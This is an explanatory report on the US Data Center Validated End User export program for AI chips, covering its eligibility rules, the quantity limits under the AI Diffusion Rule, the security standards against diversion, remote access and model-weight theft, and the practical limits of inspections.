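# Tying exports of AI chips to data center security: the Data Center Validated End User program

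## Why the United States tied chip exports to data center security

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, created the Data Center Validated End User program in October 2024 as part of its controls on advanced computer chips. The program let operators of data centers outside the United States apply for advance approval to receive the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), without a separate government permit for each shipment. In exchange, operators accepted conditions such as guarded buildings, protected networks, limits on who could use the machines, and visits by US officials. BIS rebuilt the program in January 2025 as part of a much larger rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

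### One license per shipment, or one approval

AI chips are usually exported in servers or circuit boards that hold several of them, bound for data centers with enough power and cooling for thousands. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology, apply when this hardware leaves the United States, when someone ships it from one foreign country to another, and when it changes hands within a foreign country. They also cover many chips that never enter the United States, because BIS claims authority over products that foreign firms make with certain American software, technology or equipment.

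The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items and may require a license to export any of them, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. A license permits a particular export to a particular recipient. How hard it is to get depends on the review policy for the item and the country. In January 2026, for instance, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial, under which BIS starts out expecting to deny the application, to case-by-case review.

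BIS placed controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and extended them to more countries a year later. A company filling a large data center over years might therefore have to submit several license applications, any of which could be delayed.

Validated end user (VEU) status replaces a series of individual export licenses with one review of the recipient. BIS set out the rules for data centers in the Federal Register (2024). Once BIS approves an operator, it adds the operator's name and the data center's location to a list in the regulations, and exporters may then ship eligible items there. The exporter must get a certificate from the operator before the first shipment and give written notice of what it sends. Twice a year, the operator reports its stock of chips, how it uses them and who its customers are. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the approval at any time.

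The data center program built on the existing VEU program. The general program covered companies in China and India, and its list goes back to 2007, when Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, was first listed for sites in China. The data center version was open to any country where AI chips needed a license, except those under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China. Companies with general VEU status could transfer items within the country, but data center operators could move their chips only to other approved sites of their own. BIS expected the rule to lead to only about ten applications.

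### The argument from chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), published some months before the program existed, explains at length why a government worried about AI would regulate hardware. It argues for computing power, or "compute," as a point of control in general and does not prescribe a particular policy.

Between 2010 and early 2023, the computing power used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, and over 13 years it grew by a factor of 350 million. Chips improved much more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by spending more and buying more chips. The extra spending improved their models because a model's error falls smoothly and fairly predictably as computing power, training data and model size increase. By 2024, training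 and deploying an advanced model typically took tens of thousands of advanced chips.

This step is also the one most likely to weaken over time, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues also concede that some narrow models with dangerous capabilities, such as specialized military systems, may need little computing power. A control on large clusters does not restrict those models.

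Chips are also physical objects. Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which by the paper's arithmetic draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and storage. An installation of that size is hard to hide, though someone could put one underground or inside another industrial site. Officials can also count chips and rate them. The export rules rate them by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. No comparable method works for algorithms or trained models, which anyone who has them can duplicate for almost nothing. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

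A few companies also dominate the supply chain, in chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government with authority over one of those companies can block sales to a buyer and expect the buyer not to find a comparable supplier.

A government that can block a chip export can also approve it with conditions, and it has reason to do so because delivery transfers control of the chips from the seller to the data center. As Sastry and colleagues explain, whoever possesses a chip can decide who uses it, if necessary by unplugging it from the network. Satellite images of a data center do not show what its chips compute, and finding out requires monitoring and reports from the owner. A government that cares how the chips are used therefore has to secure commitments from the operator before delivery. Afterward, its leverage to enforce them comes largely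 from the operator's wish to receive the next shipment.

BIS gave narrower reasons than the paper did. It wrote in the Federal Register that foreign adversaries seek advanced chips to improve their armed forces, and that models trained on them could make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The premise about computing power remained in place after the administration changed in 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the newest rule, describes US controls since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need to build and run frontier models.

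### Diversion, remote access and stolen weights

"Security" covers three separate problems here, and much of the later argument about the program turns on which of them a given measure addresses.

Diversion means passing exported chips to a buyer or place that the export rules forbid. Keeping an inventory and letting officials check it can help prevent this, but an inventory does not show who is using the chips. Even if every chip is in its rack, a company in Beijing that could not have bought the chips may be renting all of them over the internet.

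For years the EAR hardly covered such remote access. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On the law firm's reading, a data center could lawfully rent chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a license. (BIS took positions on the legality of some earlier arrangements in its November 2026 rule, and Morrison Foerster calls those positions contestable.) This history helps explain the appeal of attaching conditions to approvals. BIS could use an approval to get an operator to promise something the general rules did not require of others. For example, one sample condition in the 2024 rule was a commitment not to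 provide computing power above set thresholds to entities or countries of concern.

Even if an operator checks the ownership of every tenant and turns away every barred one, an employee or a middleman may still sell a truckload of servers before anyone plugs them in. Screening customers would not catch this, because those chips never appear in the rental system.

The remaining problem is theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. If an American developer runs its best model in an approved data center abroad, an intruder could copy the weights. Checking the chip inventory and customer list would not reveal the theft, because no chip would have moved and no barred customer would have opened an account. Defenses against weight theft include network security and control over staff access, which would not stop anyone from reselling hardware.

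Stealing a model's weights also avoids the need for large numbers of chips, which the argument for chip controls depends on. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen. Serving the model to a large public takes thousands, but a thief with a military or criminal purpose may not need to do that. In January 2025, BIS also placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The license requirement restricts companies that want to send their weights abroad, but only data center security helps against theft.

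### A faster route for trusted buyers

The 2024 program was as much about relief for exporters as restriction. Exports to the countries it covered already required licenses, and validated end user status added another way to obtain chips without removing any existing one.

*Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), the BIS press release that announced the program, presented it as an exchange. Operators would meet high standards of physical and cyber security up front, and in return they would get lighter licensing burdens and "facilitated access to predictable exports." In the rule itself, BIS also cited benefits that AI might bring abroad, such as tutoring systems for regions short of qualified teachers and remote monitoring of patients. It called the goal "trusted ecosystems," meaning foreign data centers full of American chips under rules acceptable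 to the US government.

These aims conflict. Each extra condition makes the fast route slower and more expensive, but a route with few conditions protects little. How many conditions an operator will accept depends on what it faces without VEU status. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the license requirement across the world, with exceptions. That would have made VEU status much more valuable to a company with plans in several countries, and BIS could have demanded more in return. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the bargain as access to the most advanced US models and large clusters of chips for entities and destinations willing to accept safety and security measures.

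The Trump administration dropped that rule but still wanted to spread American technology. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce responsible for export controls, who promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing the technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. In its November 2026 announcement of limits on remote access, BIS (2026) again said it was committed to global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Both administrations wanted foreign data centers to run on American chips, but they disagreed about what conditions to attach.

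### Do foreign buyers need American chips?

A buyer accepts inspections only if the alternatives are worse, and by May 2025 buyers had an alternative in Chinese chips. That month BIS warned companies worldwide about using advanced Chinese AI chips and named three Huawei models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains the legal theory that Chinese firms had probably designed these chips with American software, or had them made on equipment derived from American technology, without the necessary permission. Anyone who used the chips might therefore be violating the EAR.

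In its warning, BIS treated Huawei's Ascend chips as meeting the technical parameters of the category in which it controls American AI chips, so it regarded them as capable hardware, though not necessarily equal to Nvidia's best. It also made choosing them legally risky, which suggests it thought some foreign buyers might want them. But the warning does not establish that any data center, in Southeast Asia or the Gulf for example, turned down American conditions and bought from Huawei instead.

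Chinese companies provide better evidence of dependence. They have the strongest reasons to use Chinese chips, because Washington restricts exports of American ones and may restrict them further. Yet Wiley traces the November 2026 rule to concern about adversaries running workloads on chips in other countries, including through rented cloud infrastructure. The rule also has a 90-day provision for data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. If domestic chips had been a full substitute in quality, price and quantity, Chinese companies would have had much less reason to rent abroad. The shortfall may have been only in quantity, but a Chinese chip industry that cannot fill orders at home probably cannot yet equip large data centers elsewhere.

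American leverage may be weaker over ordinary foreign operators. A company that wants to train a frontier model has few alternatives to American chips, but one that wants to run smaller models for local customers may find a second-best chip good enough, and its government may prefer slower chips to American inspections. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, goes further and writes that the AI Diffusion Rule drove allied governments to negotiate with hardware suppliers outside the United States. That source is an investor newsletter arguing for free markets, and it is weak evidence for so large a claim. The underlying concern is older and sounder. Sastry and colleagues list "decoupling" among the risks of governing AI through chips, because controls give buyers and rival producers a reason to build a supply chain beyond the controls' reach. A government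 may therefore lose leverage the more it uses such controls.

Operators that did not apply to the 2024 program, or that BIS turned down, could still seek ordinary licenses for American chips. The program therefore only needed operators to value speed and predictability enough to accept its conditions, including inspections. Dependence on American chips mattered much more for the AI Diffusion Rule, which set requirements worldwide, but BIS withdrew that rule before it was clear how buyers would respond.

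### Timeline

- October 2, 2024: BIS creates the Data Center VEU as a new form of validated end user status.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which splits the status into a Universal VEU for many countries and a National VEU for a single one, with limits on quantity and a compliance date of May 15 for most provisions.
- May 13, 2025: The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and plans to rescind it, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) recounts, though the text stays in the Code of Federal Regulations.
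- November 19, 2026: A new BIS rule takes effect that formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and, according to Gayed, removes the Data Center VEU framework from the regulations as well.

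## Deciding which data centers qualify and how many chips they may hold

Under the October 2024 rule, a committee of officials judged data centers case by case, with no fixed limit on how many chips an approved operator could hold. Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule added nationality and ownership tests and set numerical limits on how much computing power a company could install and where. Much of the public debate was about those limits and about which countries BIS had put on which list.

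### The 2024 application

The program covered only countries where AI chips already needed a license, so data centers in Germany or Switzerland did not need it. It applied in places such as the Middle East and Central Asia. The United States had imposed controls there in 2023, partly out of concern that chips would end up in China, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank.

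Under the rule in the Federal Register, an approved data center could receive chips and any other items on the Commerce Department's control list that required a license and that it needed in order to operate. The exceptions were military items (the "600 series") and items controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons.

Either the operator or a company hoping to sell to it could apply. BIS wanted the names of current and potential customers, unless a law or exceptional circumstances prevented disclosure, and details of any dealings with parties on US sanctions and export blacklists. The applicant also had to explain who could enter the building or log in to the machines, how it set up accounts for cloud tenants, who supplied its network, and how it would keep prohibited vendors out. It had to state in a "technology control plan" how much computing power each intended use required,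 which could help BIS notice if an operator ordered far more chips than its declared uses needed.

For the operator to complete the process, its national government also had to approach the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances that the technology would stay safe and secure.

The End-User Review Committee, made up of members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, then reviewed the application. The rule set no thresholds for approval but listed factors for the committee to consider, including the applicant's record of complying with US export controls, its relationships with US and foreign companies, its ability to prevent misuse and diversion, and its willingness to admit US inspectors. Officials could require a visit before deciding. They also considered the host country's own export controls, so they could reject a well-run data center because of its location.

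If the committee agreed, BIS sent a letter listing the permitted items and the conditions, which it tailored to the risk it saw. One operator might only have to bar anyone working for a company on the Entity List, the main US export blacklist, while another might also have to limit the computing power it rented out. The rule gave examples of conditions, but an applicant would not know its own until the letter arrived.

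Under BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the section of the regulations that sets out the program, everything in an application still counts as a statement of fact after approval, and the operator must promptly report any material change. Conditions tied to a particular item lapse if BIS stops requiring a license to send that item to the data center's country.

### Universal and National status

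In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and divided destinations into three groups, which commentators call tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in Tier 1 could receive chips there under a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries in Group D:5, for which license applications faced a presumption of denial. Tier 2 was every other country.

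A company's treatment depended on its location and on where it and its ultimate parent were headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan faced the presumption of denial. A data center in France with an Emirati parent could not use the exception available to French-owned data centers.

At the same time, BIS split Data Center VEU status in two. The law firm Kelley Drye (2025) connects the split to how the industry works, since one company may own the building, another the chips, and others may provide security or use the computing power. The rule made the owner of the chips the applicant. Any other company that operated them needed the same status.

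Universal VEU status was for companies based in Tier 1. One approval let them build data centers anywhere outside Macau and Group D:5. BIS committed to deciding complete applications within 30 days, "as appropriate," and to adding no requirements beyond the published guidelines when granting the status. But a company had to notify BIS 180 days before any chips went to a data center in a new location.

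Companies from anywhere except Macau and the Group D:5 countries could apply for National VEU status, but they needed a separate approval for each country where they wanted to operate. BIS could add requirements depending on the location. National applicants, unlike Universal applicants, had to supply a customer list and explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

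The rule was inconsistent about how much National status depended on diplomacy. The application procedure provided that BIS "may" seek assurances from the host government, but under the guidelines a Tier 2 company qualified only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status.

### Ownership and business ties

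Applicants for either status had to show that no one in Macau or a Group D:5 country could control or influence them. BIS took the test from the manual that governs American contractors with access to classified information, and added factors such as the company's finances, its leaders' ties to those governments and any record of unauthorized technology transfer. An applicant was disqualified if it had ties to military or military-intelligence bodies that the export rules restrict, and a joint research agreement counted as a tie. The test also covered parent companies and subsidiaries.

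Applicants with Chinese investors could still qualify, but they had to report equity or debt held by anyone headquartered in a Group D:5 country, a group that includes China. The only exemption was for stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies whose shares traded mainly on a Tier 1 exchange. Applicants also had to report joint ventures with Chinese companies. Reviewers could then judge whether these links gave anyone influence.

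The rule was stricter about equipment, requiring an applicant to show that it had eliminated its dependence on advanced AI chips and networking gear from companies headquartered in Group D:5 countries. On a plain reading, an operator could not rely on Huawei chips as a backup in case it lost access to American ones.

### Where controlled models could be trained and stored

BIS also restricted what approved operators could do with the advanced closed models whose weights it had placed under export control. An operator needed further authorization to train such a model, even in part, outside Tier 1, or to rent out chips in any location for a Tier 2 company to train one. Operators could fine-tune a model, which means adapting a finished model through further training, if this used no more than 25 percent of the computing operations of the original training. They could still rent chips to customers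 who only wanted to run models, and BIS wrote that it would restrict this only if it imposed equivalent limits on data centers in the United States.

Operators could store the weights of controlled models in Tier 1 countries, or in a Tier 2 data center if a Tier 1 company owned or operated it and it met the main security standards by January 15, 2026. An American cloud company could therefore keep a controlled model in its own data center in Abu Dhabi, but an Emirati company with National status could not keep one in a data center there that it owned and ran itself, however good the security. These limits did not apply to weights that a developer had published.

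### The quantity limits

The limits on Universal VEUs were percentages of a company's total AI computing power, measured in TPP and counted across its parents and subsidiaries. Suppose an American company owns computing power equal to 1,000,000 identical chips:

- It may install at most 500,000 outside the United States (50 percent).
- Of those, at most 250,000 may be outside Tier 1 (25 percent).
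- At most 70,000 may be in any single country outside Tier 1 (7 percent).

A U.S. company with Universal status and one million chips could put up to 250,000 (25 percent) in Tier 2 countries, but no more than 70,000 (7 percent) in any one of them, so using the full 250,000 required at least four countries. It could put another 250,000 in Tier 1 countries abroad and had to keep the remaining 500,000 (50 percent) at home. A Japanese or French company with Universal status faced the same 25 and 7 percent limits but did not have to keep half its chips at home.

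Because the limits were percentages, a company could expand in a Tier 2 country only by expanding elsewhere. Putting 100,000 chips in Saudi Arabia would have required a worldwide total of about 1.43 million, or roughly 13 chips elsewhere for each one there.

National VEUs had absolute ceilings, which applied to each company in each country and rose over time. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), an analysis by a research firm, equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. At that rate, the ceilings work out as follows:

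| Period | Ceiling on installed TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 950 million | 60,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.69 billion | 170,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

These ceilings are totals, so an operator with 40,000 chips in early 2025 could add 20,000 in the next quarter. A newer chip with twice the TPP of an H100 would count twice as much toward the ceiling.

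The 790 million TPP that Rhodium Group converted was a separate limit on the chips each Tier 2 country could receive under ordinary licenses from 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval up to that total and deny applications beyond it. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could have its limit raised to as much as double, or about 100,000 H100s. Small buyers could avoid licensing through an exception that let a company outside Macau and Group D:5 receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

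The country allocation, which news reports called a cap, did not limit all the chips a country could host. BIS counted only licensed chips toward it, so chips held by National VEUs did not count. Several National VEUs could operate in one country, each with its own ceiling. Rhodium Group notes that Tier 2 countries could get around the allocation by working with approved American cloud companies. A country could therefore have had a large AI industry, provided that approved companies owned it.

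### Objections to the limits on quantity

On the day the rule came out, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it "misguided" and "sweeping overreach," Fortune (2025) reported. In its full statement, Nvidia attributed American leadership in computing to a government that had let companies compete on merit and had not dictated how they sold mainstream computers. Microsoft and Oracle had also lobbied against the rule, according to a New York Times report that Fortune (2025) cited two days later. These companies had a direct interest, because Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States and the percentage limits would have applied to any American cloud company with Universal status.

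Friendly countries had a separate grievance. The rule put Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel in Tier 2, although their buyers had generally needed no license before. Rhodium Group points out that the rule gave countries no way to move from Tier 2 to Tier 1. A government could get a larger allocation by aligning its export controls with Washington's, but it would still face a limit. BIS did not publish criteria for promotion, which could have answered this objection.

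Critics also warned that the limits would send buyers elsewhere. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) argues that a bloc of Tier 2 countries might pursue a "Third Way," which could be more disruptive than the outcomes people usually discuss. Unlike a security condition, a quantity limit does give buyers a reason to look elsewhere. An operator that needs 100,000 chips but may have only 60,000 American ones must wait or find another source for the rest, even if it is willing to admit inspectors. The rule left operators one way to buy more American chips, because less advanced ones such as Nvidia's H20 did not count against the country allocation.

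The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, instead argued in its comment to BIS that American developers need users all over the world because usage data helps them improve their models. This is a weaker case against the rule, because approved operators could still offer access to models over the internet and rent out chips to run them. A developer could therefore have kept serving customers in Tier 2 countries and learning from their usage.

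Defenders of the rule made two arguments, only one of which supports limits on quantity. The first was that controls on some countries push smuggling into others. The Carnegie Endowment observes that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and that new controls on Southeast Asia might move it to India or Latin America. This is a good reason to require licenses in countries that have done nothing wrong, but not to cap the number of chips held by a Swiss operator that can account for every one.

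The other argument was about where the AI industry should be located. Anthropic, an American AI developer, called the framework "essential" to competing with China and stopping smuggling. It urged the administration to keep and strengthen the framework and to ensure that the coming construction of AI infrastructure "takes place in America and by American firms." The percentage limits serve that purpose. Anthropic also had an interest of its own, since it competes with foreign developers for chips. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim 2025), a RAND paper published the day after BIS announced the rule, describes the framework as an attempt to use computing power as leverage to keep the lead in AI, manage security risks and spread the benefits at once. It lists the leading position the framework gives to computing providers from Tier 1 among the strategic effects,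 though a Tier 2 government could see that position as the problem.

### Objections to the approval process and security conditions

A government can impose security conditions and quantity limits separately. In 2024, BIS imposed security conditions without limiting quantities. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, chips that a Tier 2 buyer got under an ordinary license counted toward its country's allocation, but the rule did not make the VEU security guidelines a general condition of those licenses. Removing the quantity limits would therefore not have resolved the complaints about the approval process.

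Finkle criticized the rule as bureaucratic, calling it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret." BIS could reply that Universal applicants would get an answer in about a month, and that small buyers needed no license at all. That reply is only partly convincing, because the provisions on National applications set no similar deadline. Data centers in new locations also required 180 days' notice, which is a long time in a business that builds as fast as it can get power and chips.

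Dependence on diplomacy was a harder problem, and the 2024 program had it too. A data center company can hire guards and screen customers, but it cannot make its foreign ministry negotiate an arrangement, and it cannot keep one in force. The AI Diffusion Rule put most of this risk on National VEUs, although a Universal VEU could also lose its right to operate in a country if the arrangement with that country ended. The requirement still had a purpose. Only the host government can make some promises about the chips, because it runs customs and the police and can seize a data center.

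Some who worried about the rest of the rule still supported its security aims. *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), comments to BIS from the think tank CNAS, endorsed the core national security objectives and said that the rule, "despite its risks," could help preserve American leadership. In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS returned to its 2024 argument about the dangers and benefits of advanced AI. That argument supports vetting and security, but it does not by itself justify the figures of 7 percent or 50,000 chips.

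### Why BIS dropped the rule

On May 8, 2025, a week before companies had to comply, David Sacks, President Trump's top AI adviser, posted that the rule "must go" for the United States to win the AI race. A few days later, he told an investment forum in Saudi Arabia that it had restricted the spread of American technology around the world, according to CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025). When BIS announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule, it said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with regulation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by relegating them to a second tier.

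Nvidia and the rule's other critics had raised largely the same objections in January. The complaint about second-tier status concerned the country list and the limits that came with it. The complaint about burdens could also cover the security conditions, but BIS did not argue that guarding foreign data centers or checking their customers was pointless.

The Carnegie Endowment predicted that country tiers might return. It argued that if smugglers kept moving to new countries and officials grew tired of chasing them, Washington could again end up with strict controls on embargoed countries, looser ones on a broad middle group, and few or none on close allies.

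## Setting the security standards and checking that they are met

The AI Diffusion Rule set standards for how an approved data center had to protect its chips and the models on them. These standards are in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an annex to the EAR. BIS wrote them in January 2025 and gave operators until January 15, 2026, to meet those on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff. It dropped the rule eight months before that deadline and never enforced the standards.

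### What operators had to do

BIS based its computer security requirements on FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline that the US government sets for cloud services holding its unclassified data. The baseline has about 400 controls on matters such as passwords, software updates and backups. BIS also listed nine controls from the catalog behind FedRAMP, including hiring testers to try to get into the building, posting guards around the clock and running a security operations center. Most of these measures protect data, so they mainly address the theft of model weights.

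Operators also had to log how customers used the machines, including any fine-tuning of models. This security requirement is the most directly relevant to remote access, but the logs help only if the operator knows who is behind each account.

The physical standards prohibited windows in server areas and required either guard patrols around the clock or a perimeter intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. BIS also took three sections from the Defense Department's construction manual for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Operators needed mechanisms to detect tampering and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. These measures address both diversion of the chips and theft of the model weights stored on them.

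Operators had to check people with unescorted access against US sanctions lists and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Someone who had worked for a private company based in one of those places could still get access after extra vetting. BIS also required a program to detect insider threats, because screening for known ties would miss a technician with a clean record who needs money. A bribed employee could contribute to any of the three risks by letting chips out, opening an account for a barred customer or copying weights.

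The supply chain rules were mostly meant to prevent diversion. Operators and chip suppliers had to agree on a shipping plan with approved carriers, a record of who held the chips at each stage, and an inspection on arrival. They had 30 days to report a theft, which is long enough for a thief to resell the chips. At the end of a chip's life, the operator had to dispose of it verifiably.

### The six-month rule for model weights

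BIS's most specific technical requirement covered the weights of controlled models. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), these were closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, unless they were less powerful than the best model whose weights anyone could download. Operators had to store the weights on devices that no other organization used. They also had to review every interface that gave access to the weights, even indirectly, and limit its output rate to what its legitimate purpose required.

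If the permitted rate was high enough for the weights to leak out within six months, the interface had to be narrow and well defined, and the operator had to review it for ways of extracting the model. For a model whose weights take up 1 terabyte, the threshold works out as follows:

- Six months is about 15.8 million seconds.
- One terabyte is 10^12 bytes.
- 10^12 bytes divided by 15.8 million seconds is about 63 kilobytes per second.

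A public chatbot easily exceeds that. If 1,000 people each receive 100 tokens (word fragments) per second, at about four bytes per token, the service sends out 400 kilobytes per second. The chatbot would still comply if users could only send and receive text and the operator had checked the interface for attacks. The rule would have been harder to meet with researchers' internal tools. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that much popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives its users full access to the weights.

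For researchers who need to run arbitrary code, RAND itself suggests limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the weights per year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is about 320 bytes per second, about 200 times lower than the BIS threshold. The RAND limit also covers all output together, whereas BIS applied its test to each interface separately. On a plain reading, three interfaces running at 60 kilobytes per second each would all fall below the BIS threshold, yet together they could leak a terabyte in about nine weeks.

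A thief also may not need the whole terabyte. Models work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, so RAND advises calculating limits as if the weights were that small. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy takes 250 gigabytes, and an interface just below the BIS threshold could leak it in about a month and a half. RAND recommends assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the size in memory, which would lower the threshold to about 6 kilobytes per second.

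Rate limits do not protect all valuable information. BIS told operators to give proprietary training techniques the same high protection as weights, but RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### Criminals and capable states

RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. The levels are cumulative. BIS did not use them, but its requirements overlap with several of RAND's measures:

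| Level | Attackers it should stop | Comparable requirements in Supplement No. 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Outside testing, encryption, incident response |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Insider-threat program, dedicated devices for weights, restricted interfaces |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | FedRAMP High, scrutiny of investors |
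| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | None of the distinctive measures, such as a completely isolated network |

FedRAMP High is only one item on RAND's long list for SL4, so meeting it does not bring a data center to that level. The list also includes hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security, and confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is using them. BIS required limits on output but did not require hardware to enforce them. An operator that implemented the BIS standards well would probably have stopped most criminals and many insiders, but probably not a capable intelligence service determined to get a particular model.

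Some experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, describes what SL5 security might require. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The defenses include a network with no outside connections, radio shielding around the most sensitive equipment, and hardware limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold model weights. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

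The draft also identifies a weakness that matters more abroad than in the United States. Commercial AI chips have some features to protect data from the computer they are installed in, but their makers do not design them to withstand physical attack. A foreign government that seized a data center would have physical access to the chips and plenty of time to attack them. BIS's requirement for procedures to prevent seizure could help against thieves, but a private operator can do little to stop the host country's army.

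### Drone strikes in the Gulf

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon's cloud division. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and fire suppression caused water damage.

A data center could have met every physical standard in Supplement No. 10 and still suffered the same damage. Windowless walls and patrols keep out intruders, and the military manual that BIS borrowed from is mainly about protecting secrets. FedRAMP High requires disaster recovery plans, so a customer's data may survive at another site, but the chips would be lost. Thicker roofs or spreading chips among several sites might reduce the losses, while air defense is up to the host government and its allies.

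The strikes show that a government placing large clusters near a possible war has to consider destruction as well as theft. They are not evidence that the standards failed against theft, because destroying a data center does not give the attacker its chips or model weights. The strikes also make chips harder to account for, because an operator could report chips as destroyed when someone had taken them.

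### What each check would miss

Once a year, an outside assessor had to certify that the data center met the FedRAMP-based requirements. BIS accepted only assessors that the FedRAMP office recognized and that had already certified a cloud service at the High level. This kept out inexperienced firms, but operators around the world would have depended on a pool of assessors built to serve the US government. Assessors test security controls, so a data center could pass while renting chips to a front company. Its controls could also lapse between annual assessments.

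Another, smaller drawback of relying on FedRAMP was that the program kept changing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) reports that "High" is now "Class D" and that the program no longer requires cloud companies to report incidents involving only a potential loss of data security. BIS would have had to decide whether these changes also applied to an export condition written in 2025.

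Every February 1 and August 1, operators had to report their chips by facility, including any that they had lost, damaged, moved or resold. Someone who removed chips on February 2 would have had almost six months before the next report. BIS asked for a complete accounting, but its requirement for a detailed list of installed chips, read literally, left out those in Tier 2 countries, where the risk of diversion was greater. This was probably a drafting mistake, and a separate line covered total computing power there. Even an accurate count would not have detected remote access to the chips.

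Operators had to keep their records for five years and hand them over on request, which would help investigators reconstruct a scheme after a tip. But operators write these records themselves, and a dishonest operator can falsify them. US officials could check the records against the building during a site visit, if they had the staff and the host government let them in.

### Inspections and smuggling in practice

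The original VEU program soon had trouble securing access to the companies it approved. BIS approved the first five, all in China, in 2007. When GAO reviewed the program in September 2008, Commerce had no agreement with Beijing specifically covering visits to those companies, and GAO doubted that Commerce could ensure that they used American chipmaking equipment as intended. A company may also change considerably in the decade after it passes a review. One of the five, the chipmaker SMIC, has been on the Entity List since December 2020.

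Staffing is the other constraint. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS added license requirements for five countries in November 2026 because of the risk of diversion. Four of them (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) are in that officer's region.

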